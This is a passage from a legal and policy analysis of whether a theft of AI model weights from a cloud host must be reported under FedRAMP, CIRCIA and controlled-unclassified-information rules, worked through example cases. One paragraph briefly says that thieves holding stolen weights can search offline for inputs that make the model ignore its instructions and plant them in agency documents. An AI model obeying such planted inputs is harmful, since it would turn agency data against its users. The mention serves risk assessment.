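| Existing 20x pilot | Older pilot rule, unless the host has already adopted the new one | New rule due; the grace period ends at the first independent assessment begun after January 1 | New rule, unless that assessment has not yet begun |
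| New 20x, applied for since July 4, 2026 | New rule | New rule | New rule |

In early 2027, a Rev5 host that has not yet switched to the new procedures will be late but still certified, and FedRAMP's timetable does not specify which reporting duty applies if someone steals weights from it then. The sensible reading is that the older procedures apply until the host adopts the new ones, since otherwise it would have no FedRAMP reporting duty during those months.

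FedRAMP grants no extensions after the grace period. Its *Important Deadlines* warns that a host still not following the rules will lose its certification, with public notice, until it complies. The programme will take no other punitive action. The 2026 rules expire by the end of 2028, so FedRAMP will have to decide again what a host must report.

### Are weights federal customer data?

Once the new rules apply, most cases depend on the definition of federal customer data. FedRAMP (2026) defines it as electronic material of any kind that agencies, or the people they authorize, "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to a cloud service. The definition excludes account information, telemetry and similar metadata that the host generates. A note adds that the term refers only to data that federal agency customers own.

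Unmodified commercial weights fail on both points because the developer supplied them and owns them. Agencies can agree broader terms with a host, and FedRAMP tells hosts to consult a lawyer about such agreements. But a licence to use a model would not normally transfer the weights to the agency.

The answer could change if the agency supplies the model. If an agency trains its own model and uploads it to a host, it owns the weights, so they are federal customer data. If it uploads a model licensed from a developer, the main definition of federal customer data covers the weights, but the note about ownership appears to exclude them. FedRAMP has not resolved the conflict.

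Fine-tuned weights are harder to classify. The agency supplies the documents, and the host's software uses them to produce new weights that the agency never uploaded, so a host could say that it produced the weights itself. But the weights have little in common with the account records and telemetry that the definition excludes, and the agency stores them in the service, often under its own encryption key. Who owns them depends on the contract.

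Even if the fine-tuned weights are not federal customer data, the training documents are, and the host may have to report because models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. If a thief could recover such passages from the stolen weights, the theft would affect the documents' confidentiality. The host would need to judge how likely that is for the particular model, even if the document files were untouched.

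### When harm to agency data is likely

Theft of unmodified weights can still be reportable if it makes harm to agency data likely. FedRAMP defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability based on context, and gives no percentage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) interprets the final rules as ending the duty to report a merely potential loss.

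Suppose an intruder uses an administrator credential that opens both the weights and an agency's stored files. Under the older rule, the host would have had to report this because the intruder could have read the files. Under the new rule, the host must have some reason to think the intruder did read them or soon will. That reason might be evidence that the intruder listed the contents of the agency's folders or stayed in the system for weeks. The evidence would be stronger if the intruder copied the weights from the memory of a machine that was answering the agency's prompts, because that memory also held the prompts in readable form.

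A report is less likely to be required if the agency encrypted its files with a key that the stolen credential could not use, or if the host keeps no prompts for that model. On AWS, for example, prompt retention varies from one Claude model to another, so two thefts by the same method could differ in whether they must be reported.

Clean logs help the host only if they are complete. An administrator credential may let an intruder switch logging off or delete entries. In its definitions, FedRAMP tells a host that does not know how badly an incident has affected customers to assume the worst until it can prove otherwise. Strictly, that instruction applies to rating an incident, which the host does after deciding that the incident is reportable. But it would be odd for a host to assume the worst about missing logs when it sets the deadline and not when it decides whether to report at all.

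Integrity needs a separate check because someone who can copy weights may also be able to replace them, and an altered model could corrupt any agency files it edits. The host can compare a digital fingerprint of its stored weights with one taken from the developer's original. If the two match, it can be fairly confident that the stored model is unchanged. The risk of tampering also makes it hard for a host to argue that its weight store is outside the certified service, because an assessment covers resources that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of agency data, according to the auditing firm Schellman.

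An agency might also argue that the stolen copy itself endangers its data. Thieves who have the weights on their own machines can search for as long as they like for inputs that make the model ignore its instructions, then plant those inputs in documents that the agency will feed to the same model. The danger is real, but it depends on several further steps by people whose plans the host does not know, so on the day of the theft a host could reasonably call the harm possible rather than likely.

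### Five ratings and the deadline

For a reportable incident, the host can estimate a "Potential Agency Impact N-rating", which FedRAMP shortens to PAIN. The rating reflects how badly the incident affects customers and, at the upper levels, how many agencies it affects:

- N1 means a minimal effect on one or more agencies, such as slower performance that some users notice.
- N2 means a narrow effect on one or more agencies, such as the exposure of an extremely limited amount and type of agency data.
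- N3 means a disruptive effect on one agency, such as the exposure of large amounts or many types of data.
- N4 means a disruptive effect on several agencies, or a debilitating effect on one, such as the exposure of most of the federal customer data.
- N5 means a debilitating effect on more than one agency.

The estimate is optional, but a host that skips it must treat every reportable incident as N5, which lets it run a single automated process. The deadline for the first report depends on the rating and the host's class.

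| Rating | Classes A and B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 to N5 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| N2 | 1 business day | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| N1 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 hour |

These times are recommendations for Class A hosts. A Class D host with an incident rated N3 or higher must also send updates every three hours and a final report within three hours of recovery. The first report covers the timeline, the effect on agency data, the recovery plan and the agencies likely to be affected, but the host may send whatever information it has.

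The fifteen-minute deadline starts only when the host has concluded that it must report and has finished any rating, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). By then the host may be hours or even days into its response. The older rule allowed one hour from when the security team identified the incident, so a report can come later under the new rule, even though the deadline is shorter.

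FedRAMP's guidance on delay is not entirely consistent. Its rules require a host to evaluate incidents "promptly", which it defines as without unnecessary delay. Yet according to the outcome notice, a host that regularly waits days before evaluating does not violate the procedures, though its customers may reconsider using it. The first report must include the times of detection and evaluation, so an agency can see how long its host took. If the host decides that a theft of weights is not reportable, it sends no report, and the agency does not get those times.

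### From the host to the agency, and from the agency to CISA

Hosts must notify "all affected parties", which FedRAMP limits to federal entities. The term always includes FedRAMP and the agencies that an incident directly affects. A developer is a private company, so this rule doesn't require hosts to notify it, even when the same intrusion exposes both agency data and the developer's weights.

On November 2, FedRAMP made it optional for hosts to post incident reports in their trust centers, the online repositories where each host shares security documents with agencies and other parties it has agreed to include (*Changelog*, 2026). A developer may therefore not find reports there. The changes listed up to December 1 do not alter what triggers a report or the deadlines.

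The final rules also don't require hosts to notify CISA, though the April draft did whenever an incident affected agency data. Commenters had pointed out that a host cannot judge what an incident means for an agency's work. In FedRAMP's example, a host might report the theft of all the agency data it holds, and the agency might then explain that the files were copies of public information. Some hosts may still have to notify CISA under older contracts. Reporting duties for critical infrastructure, under the law known as CIRCIA, are unrelated to FedRAMP certification.

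FedRAMP now expects the agency to tell CISA. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires this report, and CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* set a one-hour time frame for it. The guidelines bind civilian executive-branch agencies, while reports from anyone else are voluntary. FedRAMP shortened several deadlines in its draft because agencies would need the facts quickly to make these reports.

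Under this arrangement, an agency that learned of a theft of weights from a service it relies on might have to report it to CISA, even though the host had no duty to tell the agency. The agency's duty would come from FISMA's definition of an incident, which covers jeopardy to an information system no matter who owns the information on it. FedRAMP borrowed that definition for its first step.

Congress may also have to be notified. Under FISMA, an agency must notify congressional committees of a "major incident" within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. The White House budget office, OMB, defines the term, and its annual guidance has for years included incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy. A foreign government's theft of a leading model might meet that definition even if no agency data were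 affected, but the agency would first have to know about the theft. Young (2025), in *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements*, warned that poor reporting can make sophisticated threats harder to detect and investigate. As of mid-2026, the White House list of memoranda showed no newer annual guidance.

### The example case under both rules

Assume that the host holds an existing Rev5 certification at Class D and that its security team identified the theft at 09:00 on Monday.

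If the host still follows the older rule, it must report version A even though only the developer's commercial weights are missing. It must notify FedRAMP and the contacts at the civilian agency and the DoD office by 10:00. It should also notify CISA by then, because a stolen credential probably counts as one of the attack routes on CISA's list. Version B has the same deadline and recipients.

If the host has adopted the new rule, whether it must report in version A depends on what else the stolen credential could reach. If the credential reached only the weight store, and the remaining weights match the developer's original, the host owes no report. If it also reached the agencies' files, but complete logs show that nobody opened them, the host could probably still decide not to report. If several hours of logs are missing, it would be safer to treat harm as likely and report. If the team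 finished its evaluation at 13:00, the first report would then be due by 13:15, or by 14:00 if the host had rated the incident N1 or N2.

Version B is probably reportable under the new rule because the DoD office's documents influenced the stolen weights. FedRAMP's definition of an agency includes military departments, so the host must notify both the DoD office and FedRAMP, again within 15 minutes of finishing its evaluation unless the rating is N1 or N2. The civilian agency supplied none of those documents and might receive no notice.

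The two government customers could know very different amounts about the theft of version A. The DoD office and CISA would both learn of it under the defense rules, whatever FedRAMP requires. CISA could then know about it before the civilian agency that uses the model does.

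## Would CIRCIA require a report to CISA?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does not yet require a host or developer to report a theft of weights to CISA. It will require companies in important sectors of the economy to report serious cyber incidents, but only once CISA finishes the rule that defines who must report and what. Under the version CISA proposed in 2024, a host would probably have to report a theft of valuable weights within 72 hours, and the developer might owe a separate report on the same theft. Unlike the defense and FedRAMP rules, which apply to a host because it sells to the government, CIRCIA will also cover many companies with no government customers.

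### What Congress fixed and what it left open

CIRCIA requires a "covered entity" to report a "covered cyber incident" within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to define most of what those two terms cover, and Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) warns that the final rule could materially change the law's scope. Congress did set a minimum level of seriousness for incidents, which CISA can raise but not lower.

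CISA published the proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), on April 4, 2024, and then had 18 months to issue a final rule. It missed that deadline, and a shutdown at its parent department, Homeland Security, further disrupted the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the law firm Wiley described the review as companies' last chance to comment. The rule was still awaiting review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

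The 2024 proposal is therefore the best available guide to what a host or developer would have to do. Companies can already report to CISA voluntarily, and Mascellino notes that CISA has expanded its form to collect more detail about attackers' methods.

### Is the host covered?

The proposal covers an entity in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it is too large to count as a small business or meets any of several more specific criteria. The sectors include energy, financial services, information technology and the defense industrial base. A company can be in a sector without owning anything critical. The food and agriculture sector, for example, includes more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service businesses. CISA says organizations such as law firms, advertising firms and think tanks generally fall outside every sector.

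A cloud company fits in the information technology sector, and large ones are well above any small business limit. A small host would also be covered if it "knowingly provides or supports" information technology for the federal government. Another criterion covers any contractor that must report incidents under DFARS 252.204-7012, the defense safeguarding clause. A host with a government cloud region would meet at least one of these criteria.

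Coverage applies to the whole company because CISA interprets "entity" as a legal organization, not a particular system or building. The host could therefore have to report a theft from its commercial region even if its government region was untouched. By contrast, the cloud clause in defense contracts covers only incidents related to the service the Defense Department buys.

### Is the developer covered?

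The sector descriptions come from plans that government and industry wrote around 2015, before companies sold large language models. Nobody had updated the plans when CISA published its proposal. A company that sells software or access to an AI model still looks like an information technology business, and CISA offers to help any company that is unsure.

Most leading developers would then be covered because of their size. The Small Business Administration sets a size limit for each industry, in employees or annual revenue, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model is probably above it. A new laboratory with rich investors but few employees and no product might not be.

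Such a laboratory could still meet one of the specific criteria. If it knows that a host offers its model to federal agencies, it arguably "supports" a service to the government, although it is unclear from the proposal whether licensing the model to the host is enough. The proposal also covers companies that sell or license software with privileged access to computers or networks. A laboratory might meet this criterion if it also sells an AI agent with such access, since weights alone have none.

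CISA's explanation of the proposal says an organization could be covered if it holds sensitive intellectual property whose compromise could seriously harm national or economic security, even if the theft was unlikely to help anyone disrupt critical infrastructure. That description fits a frontier AI developer well. But CISA offered it to illustrate how it had weighed the factors Congress listed, and did not make it a separate criterion. To be covered, a developer would still have to exceed the size limit or meet one of the criteria in the rule.

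The rule may not cover foreign developers. CISA would apply it only to organizations with legal presence or standing in the United States, and storing weights on an American company's servers may not establish either.

### What makes an incident reportable

The proposal defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually jeopardizes an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. As in the defense clauses, the information can belong to anyone. Unlike those clauses, the definition does not require the intruder to use a computer network, so it would probably cover the theft of a readable drive. Losing an encrypted drive might not count, because Congress excluded incidents in which the danger is imminent but not actual.

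To be reportable, an incident must also be "substantial", meaning it leads to at least one of four impacts. The impact must have occurred. By contrast, a potentially adverse effect is enough under the defense clauses, and FedRAMP's new rule covers likely harm to agency data.

### Substantial loss of confidentiality

The first impact is a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a covered entity's systems or networks. CISA's definition of confidentiality includes protecting proprietary information, so the loss need not involve personal records. Whether the loss is substantial depends on factors such as its type, volume, impact and duration. A large data breach or other "meaningful exfiltration" would typically qualify, and so could brief access to privileged credentials.

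CISA lists ten examples of incidents that would probably be reportable. None mentions trade secrets or AI models, but one is close to a theft of weights. In that example, someone deliberately takes sensitive data without authority, perhaps by compromising the systems that manage logins or by downloading the data to a flash drive or an online storage account. An intruder who uses an administrator's stolen credential to send a model to an outside server has done much the same thing. The example fits only if the weights are sensitive data, which the host could hardly deny for a leading commercial model whose developer has kept them secret.

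Congress told CISA to consider the type, volume and sensitivity of the data and how many people an incident affects, including those affected indirectly or only potentially. That might include the victims of later misuse of the weights. A host could still argue against reporting because nobody's personal information was exposed, and its argument would be stronger if the model was old or small and had little remaining value. If the developer had already published the weights, copying them would not make them any less confidential, but the break-in might still be reportable if the intruder had long or privileged access to the host's systems.

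A theft that is not substantial at first can become substantial later. CISA gives the example of a thief who leaks the stolen data or credibly threatens to. A host that decided not to report the theft of an older model would have to reconsider if the weights appeared on a public website.

### Harm to safety and disruption of business

The second impact is a serious effect on the safety and resiliency of the covered entity's operational systems and processes. A theft alone would not normally have this effect, because copying a model leaves the original running. If a thief later used the model to attack a power company, the damaged systems would belong to the power company, which would have its own incident to report. Much of the danger that a stolen model poses to the public therefore falls outside this test.

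The third impact is a disruption of the covered entity's ability to do business or deliver goods or services. CISA appears to mean a more immediate disruption than lost sales, since its examples involve systems that are down for an extended period and customers who cannot reach their accounts. A competitor that sold cheap access to a stolen model could badly hurt the developer's sales without causing that kind of disruption.

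Responding to a theft could cause a disruption of that kind, because CISA would count a shutdown that a company orders to contain an attack. A host that took a model offline for several days while it searched for the intruder might therefore have to report the incident, whatever the value of the weights. A brief interruption would normally be too minor to count.

### Access through a compromised cloud provider

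The fourth impact fits the developer's position best. It is unauthorized access to a covered entity's system or network, or to nonpublic information in it, through a compromise of a cloud provider, another outside company that hosts the entity's data, or a hardware or software supplier.

The access does not have to be substantial. CISA reasoned that a single break-in at a provider can have serious national effects even if each affected company suffers little harm. It said the attacks on SolarWinds and Kaseya, in which intruders used one supplier to reach many of its customers, were major reasons Congress passed the law.

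Unpublished weights are nonpublic information, and an intruder who steals them from a host does so by compromising a cloud provider. But the proposal requires the information to be in the *covered entity's* system, so the developer's arrangement with the host matters. A developer that rents machines and runs its own service on them can plausibly call that rented environment its own system, even though the host owns the hardware. It would then have to report the theft.

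The case is weaker when the developer licenses its model to the host. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, the weights sit in a deployment account that the developer cannot access, and it would be odd to call this account the developer's system. But the proposal's definition of an information system does not mention ownership or control, so a developer could not be certain that it had no duty. CISA also wants to see how far an incident at a provider has spread, which gives some support to a broad reading. If a thief took several developers' models from one host, a report from each developer would help to show this, although the host's own report might show it just as well.

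A host can meet the same test if the intruder gets in through one of the host's suppliers. The second break-in at Fireworks AI began at an outside cloud provider. If the proposal had been in force and had covered Fireworks, the company would probably have had to report that intrusion regardless of how much the intruders took.

The test does not cover every theft from a rented server. If the thief enters the developer's account with the developer's stolen password, nobody has compromised the host. The developer would then have to decide whether it had suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality.

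### Two reports on one theft

According to CISA, a provider must report only if it is a covered entity and itself experiences one of the four impacts, so harm to a customer from a break-in at the host is not enough by itself. A large host that loses a valuable model from its own servers would probably meet both conditions. The developer could also have to report, because the intruder accessed its information. CISA gives a similar example in which ransomware at a medical records company leaves a hospital unable to operate. The hospital would have to report, and the records company might too.

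By the same reasoning, a private customer such as a bank might have to report the theft of its copy of a hosted model that it had fine-tuned on its own records, especially if the bank controlled the storage and the encryption key. Federal agencies that must report incidents to CISA under FISMA are exempt from reporting them again under CIRCIA.

All of these reports go to CISA. The proposal does not require the host or CISA to notify the developer whose weights were exposed. It lets a covered entity authorize another company to file on its behalf, so a developer could agree in advance that its host would file for both of them. The developer would remain responsible if the host failed to file.

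### When the 72 hours start

The deadline runs from when a covered entity "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. The company does not have to know the cause. CISA would expect a report if the company reasonably believes that one of the impacts has occurred and that someone may have acted without authority. For the fourth impact, a reasonable belief that the access came through a compromised provider is enough.

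Suppose a host sees a large outbound transfer at 09:00 and takes it for a scheduled backup. At 14:00 its security team discovers that someone started the transfer with a stolen credential. The 72 hours would probably start at 14:00, even if the team did not know how the thief obtained the credential.

The developer has its own reporting period, which may start much later than the host's. Often it will start when the host tells the developer about the exposure. If the developer first sees its weights on a public website, it will know that someone leaked them but may not know where they were leaked from. It could more easily suspect a particular host if only that host held a copy.

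The first report must describe the affected systems, the kinds of information taken, the method of attack and the company's defenses, as far as the company knows them. The list does not include a copy of the stolen files. The company must then promptly send any substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also keep logs, forensic images and records of what the intruder took for at least two years after its last required report, while the defense clauses require only 90 days.

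A company that paid a thief to keep stolen weights private might also have to report the payment within 24 hours of making it. The proposal's definition of a ransomware attack includes using a digital mechanism to compromise the confidentiality of data for extortion, so the attacker does not have to lock any files.

### Can a report to another agency count?

The proposal would accept a report to another agency in place of a CIRCIA report only if that agency has a published agreement with CISA. The other agency must require substantially similar information, receive it early enough to share it with CISA by the CIRCIA deadline, and have a means of sharing it. A host that already reports to the Defense Department under DFARS could use that report if the department made such an agreement, but the host would have to check that the agreement covered its particular report.

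Companies have complained for years about overlapping reporting rules. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. His statement does not guarantee that CISA will have an agreement with any particular agency.

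### Protection for companies that report

The proposal protects developers and hosts that may hesitate to give the government details of a valuable stolen model. Reports are exempt from disclosure under federal and state freedom of information laws, and filing one does not waive trade secret protection. Regulators generally may not use information obtained solely from a report to take action against the company. The government may use reports only for limited purposes, including responding to cyber threats and prosecuting espionage or trade secret theft.

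Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, and neither side in a lawsuit can use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. This protection does not cover the facts of the incident, so a developer that sued its host over a theft could still seek the host's logs and ordinary investigation records.

### What happens if a company does not report

The proposal sets no fine for a missing report. If CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report, it can send a request for information. That reason can come from public reporting, so a leaked model or a news story might be enough to start an inquiry. If the company does not answer adequately by the deadline, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, but no sooner than 72 hours after the request. The company then has seven days to ask the director to withdraw the subpoena. If the company still refuses to comply,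 the Attorney General can take it to court, where a judge can punish it for contempt.

The protections for reports do not apply to information a company hands over under a subpoena. CISA may pass that information to prosecutors or regulators if it could support a case. A host that sells to the government also risks suspension or debarment from federal contracts. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a report faces criminal penalties.

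### How the final rule might be narrower

Many companies thought the proposal went too far. According to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), commenters objected that it would cover too many companies, flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents and collect too much sensitive information from victims. They also wanted CISA to do more to align the proposal with other reporting rules. CISA took extra time to reconsider and planned online town hall meetings for March and April 2026. It issued a further notice in the Federal Register (2026) on May 26, and the meetings were over by early July. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* cites a complaint from the meetings that energy and water companies may have to file several reports on one incident.

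CISA had answered some of these objections in the 2024 proposal, after an earlier round of comments. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only critical infrastructure, or only part of that infrastructure. CISA replied that Congress had chosen broader words and that it needed reports from many kinds of company to spot trends and warn others. Congress had already restricted which incidents CISA could ask about, so restricting the companies too would leave it with too few reports. CISA also rejected a proposal to count only incidents on critical systems, because an attack on a system that seems unimportant can still do serious damage. The final rule may depart from these positions.

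A narrower definition of covered entity would probably affect developers before hosts. If CISA covered only owners and operators of critical infrastructure, a developer could argue that it trains models and runs no infrastructure the country depends on. A large cloud host serving the government would have difficulty making that argument. If CISA dropped only the size test, a developer's duty might depend on whether licensing a model to a government host counts as supporting a federal service.

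Changes to the definition of an incident could remove weights from the rule altogether. If CISA counted a loss of confidentiality only when it interfered with an important service, a thief could copy the most valuable model on a host's servers without triggering a report, because the service would keep working. Adding the word "substantial" to the test for access through a cloud provider would have a smaller effect, requiring developers to judge how much the stolen model mattered.

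CISA might also reinterpret the statute's wording on cloud providers, which refers to "unauthorized access or disruption of business or industrial operations due to loss of service" through a compromised provider. CISA's proposal treats unauthorized access as enough by itself, but "due to loss of service" could be read as applying to the access as well. On that reading, the developer would not have to report under this test if the model never went offline.

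### The example case under the proposal

If the theft in the example case happened before the final rule took effect, neither the host nor the developer would have to report it under CIRCIA. Suppose instead that the proposed rule were in force unchanged.

In version A, the host is covered because it knowingly provides computing services to the federal government. The theft of valuable, unpublished weights is probably a substantial loss of confidentiality. The host must report it by 09:00 on Thursday, 72 hours after discovering the copying. The report should include the clean logs for prompts and agency files, but the host would have to file even though those logs are clean.

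It is less clear whether the developer must report, because the host stores the weights on its own systems. If those systems count as the developer's, and the host tells the developer about the theft at 15:00 on Wednesday, the developer has 72 hours to report, until 15:00 on Saturday. If the host says nothing and the weights appear online three months later, the developer's 72 hours would start no earlier than when they appear.

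In version B, the host has the same deadline but a stronger reason to call the loss substantial, because training on controlled defense documents affected the stolen weights. The host would have to tell CISA what kinds of information the thief acquired, and could not safely describe the files as an ordinary commercial model.

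## Do weights trained on controlled or classified government information change the answer?

The thief in version B of the example case took a model trained on controlled defense documents, but none of the documents. Whether the host has lost controlled information therefore depends on whether the weights have the same legal status as the documents. They probably do if someone could use the model to recover controlled information, though no regulation addresses the question directly. In some cases the weights' status doesn't matter, because several rules apply to any break-in on a system that holds controlled or classified information, whatever the intruder took.

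### How information becomes CUI

The National Archives runs the programme for controlled unclassified information (CUI) under a 2016 regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002 (eCFR, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, 2016). Information counts as CUI only if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, created or possessed it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it. The Archives lists the qualifying categories in a public registry, and agencies cannot add their own. An agency's general authority to assess risks is not enough, so an agency could not declare a commercial model to be CUI merely because its theft would be dangerous.

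The definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from the government or anyone acting for it. This exclusion will normally cover unmodified commercial weights.

Information keeps its CUI status when it is reused in a new document. If an engineer paraphrases a controlled manual in a report, which the regulation calls "re-use", the report also contains CUI. The regulation is most explicit about documents older than the CUI programme, which began in November 2016. An agency that re-uses qualifying information from them must designate the new document, or any "other re-use", as CUI. A related passage covers information "derived from" these older documents, but only if the derived information itself qualifies as CUI. A summary that leaves out everything sensitive does not become CUI just because its source was.

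Controlled unclassified information (CUI) must be protected even if it is unlabeled or has been disclosed without authorization. If fine-tuned weights are CUI, they remain CUI after a thief posts them online.

### A new object or a container?

The argument against treating fine-tuned weights as controlled unclassified information (CUI) is that they look nothing like the documents used to train them. No single weight corresponds to a sentence, and nobody can read the documents by opening the file. The CUI regulation defines re-use as incorporating, restating or paraphrasing information in a new document, and adjusting billions of weights is not obviously any of these.

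The defense safeguarding clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, gives this argument some support. A contractor that passes information to a subcontractor must decide whether the information "retains its identity as covered defense information". This implies that information can lose its protected identity as people work on it. But the clause also covers information that a contractor develops for a defense contract, so weights are not excluded just because the host produced them.

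On the other side, weights can hold information even though nobody can read them directly, just as a compressed file does before the right software opens it. The Archives' definition of a "document" includes "data compilations from which information can be obtained, including materials used in data processing". Weights fit that description well, since anyone who runs the model can obtain information by asking it questions, and researchers have extracted passages of training text from models. A model can also disclose controlled information without repeating the original wording, for example if it was trained on maintenance manuals and its answer to a stranger reveals how often a certain part fails.

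The second argument is stronger when someone can extract controlled information from the model. A model that an office trained to answer questions about its manuals almost certainly contains CUI. One trained only to sort incoming documents into five folders may contain very little. An agency could test for this by asking both the fine-tuned model and the original model questions that the documents answer. If only the fine-tuned model answers correctly, the weights probably hold the information. If neither does, the agency still can't rule that out, because a thief with a copy can spend years trying to extract it.

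A few controlled facts might also make an entire file of weights CUI. An agency can mark one paragraph of a document as controlled and leave the rest alone, but nobody can reliably do that with weights. Some fine-tuning methods avoid this problem by storing the changes in a small separate file and leaving the original weights unchanged. A thief who took only the original weights would then have nothing that came from the government.

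DoD, the standards agency NIST and the NSA do not appear to have published a position on whether training on CUI makes a model CUI. The nearest official guidance comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the CUI programme at the National Archives. In a March 30, 2026 notice on using classified information and CUI with AI, ISOO (2026) acknowledged that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can develop guidance and risk policies for it. *CUI handling for federal AI systems*, from the consultancy Precision Federal, directly addresses the question and recommends treating fine-tuned weights as CUI when they carry CUI content. That advice has no legal force, but following it would probably leave a host better placed after a theft.

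An agency can also remove the doubt before training begins by designating the future weights as CUI, if they will contain information in a registry category. A weights file has no page to label, but the regulation allows other methods when ordinary marking is impractical, such as a user agreement or an on-screen warning.

### The proposed government-wide rule

Civilian agencies that designate weights as CUI do not yet have a standard clause requiring contractors to report the loss of those weights. The Archives' regulation binds companies only through their agreements with agencies. Those agreements must require a company to report any failure to follow the handling rules, but the regulation sets no deadline in hours. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rules for all federal agencies, does not yet contain specific requirements for protecting CUI (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues,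 *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*, 2026). Individual agencies have written their own clauses, including DoD's safeguarding clause and Homeland Security's *Safeguarding of controlled unclassified information* (2023), in effect since July 2023.

On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council, which writes these purchasing rules, proposed a standard clause for every agency as part of a wider procurement overhaul. For each contract, the agency would fill in a form identifying the CUI, and the contractor would have to protect that information and report incidents. Like the defense clause, the new clause would exempt commercially available off-the-shelf items, but a host could hardly claim that exemption for a model it had trained on an agency's own documents.

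Under the proposal, a "CUI incident" would include unauthorized disclosure, improper modification or improper destruction of CUI. It would also include "unauthorized access to the information system on which the CUI resides", according to the definition quoted in Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). If an agency's prompts contain CUI and an intruder breaks into the system that stores them, the host would have to report the incident even if the intruder took only unmodified commercial weights. Whether the weights themselves are CUI would matter mainly when the system held no other CUI.

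A host that wanted to avoid reporting in that situation could cite a new exclusion in the proposal. It would cover information that a contractor creates or possesses if no law, regulation or government policy specifically requires the *contractor* to control it. The host could point out that no such law mentions the fine-tuned weights it creates. An agency would reply that a law protecting technical data protects it in any format. The host would have a stronger argument where the underlying law only permits the agency to protect the information and imposes no duty on contractors.

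#### Deadlines and recipients

Contractors would have to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The Council's first draft, in January 2025, gave them eight hours and also covered suspected incidents, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes New FAR CUI Rule* (2025). Wiley attributes the longer deadline to industry comments and to the Council's wish to match the defense clause and receive more accurate first reports.

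Law firms disagree about whether a suspected incident would still have to be reported. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026) describes both suspected and confirmed incidents as reportable. Wiley, Cassidy and colleagues, and Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) all conclude that the Council dropped suspected incidents, and the definition Wiley quotes supports them. On that reading, a host that only suspected a break-in could investigate first. It would have to report once it had confirmed unauthorized access to a system holding CUI, even if it could not tell, because of missing logs, whether the intruder had copied the weights.

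Contractors would send reports on civilian contracts to a CISA website and reports on defense contracts to DIBNet. They would also have to tell their contracting officer that they had filed. A subcontractor would report directly to the government, then notify the contracting officer and the company that hired it.

After an incident, the contractor would have to inventory all the CUI the intruder reached or could have reached. For fine-tuned weights, this would presumably mean identifying the training documents. A host that deletes those documents after training would therefore need to keep a list of them.

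The proposal has an exception that could cover most government cloud hosts. Cassidy and colleagues explain that a FedRAMP-authorized provider would report an incident on its certified service only through FedRAMP's incident procedures. The Council published its proposal one day before FedRAMP launched its narrower rules, under which a host reports only if an incident affects agency data or is likely to. If an intruder entered a system that holds CUI, but complete logs showed that the intruder opened only the commercial weights, the host could correctly conclude under those rules that it owes no report, and then argue that the CUI clause requires nothing more. If the exception instead applies only to incidents that the host reports to FedRAMP, the host would still have to notify CISA or DoD. The final rule would need to make clear which reading applies.

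#### Objections and status

Some companies still considered 72 hours too short. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 calendar days, as Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*. The Chamber of Commerce complained that contractors would have to report to different agencies rather than one central hub.

Other objections concern how a contractor should recognize CUI. Under the proposal, a contractor that found what looked like unmarked CUI would have to tell the agency within 72 hours and protect it until the contracting officer decided whether it was CUI. A host could use this procedure to get a ruling on fine-tuned weights as soon as it had trained them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on FAR Part 40 (FAR Case 2026-001)* (2026), from an association of companies that sell commercial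 products to the government, opposed a similar duty for bidders and argued that only the agency should be responsible for marking CUI.

The Coalition also wanted a narrower definition of unauthorized disclosure, limited to people not authorized to see the information. Under that definition, an authorized engineer who opened fine-tuned weights in violation of an internal policy would not have caused an incident. The Coalition also objected to a ban on contractors using government information for their "own purposes", because it thought the ban could cover lawful activities. For AI companies, the ban would have the useful side effect of stopping a host from training its general commercial models on an agency's non-public documents. Such training might make the commercial weights CUI too.

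The proposed rule specifies no penalties, but Mayer Brown warns that contractors could still face contract termination, exclusion from future contracts or a False Claims Act case. The rule was pending on October 7, 2026, when lawyers told Starks it could become final as early as the end of the year. It apparently had not become final by early December.

### Classified information and classified systems

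A company that holds classified information needs a security clearance and must follow separate reporting rules, 32 CFR 117.8 (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*). Three of the duties they impose could apply to stolen weights.

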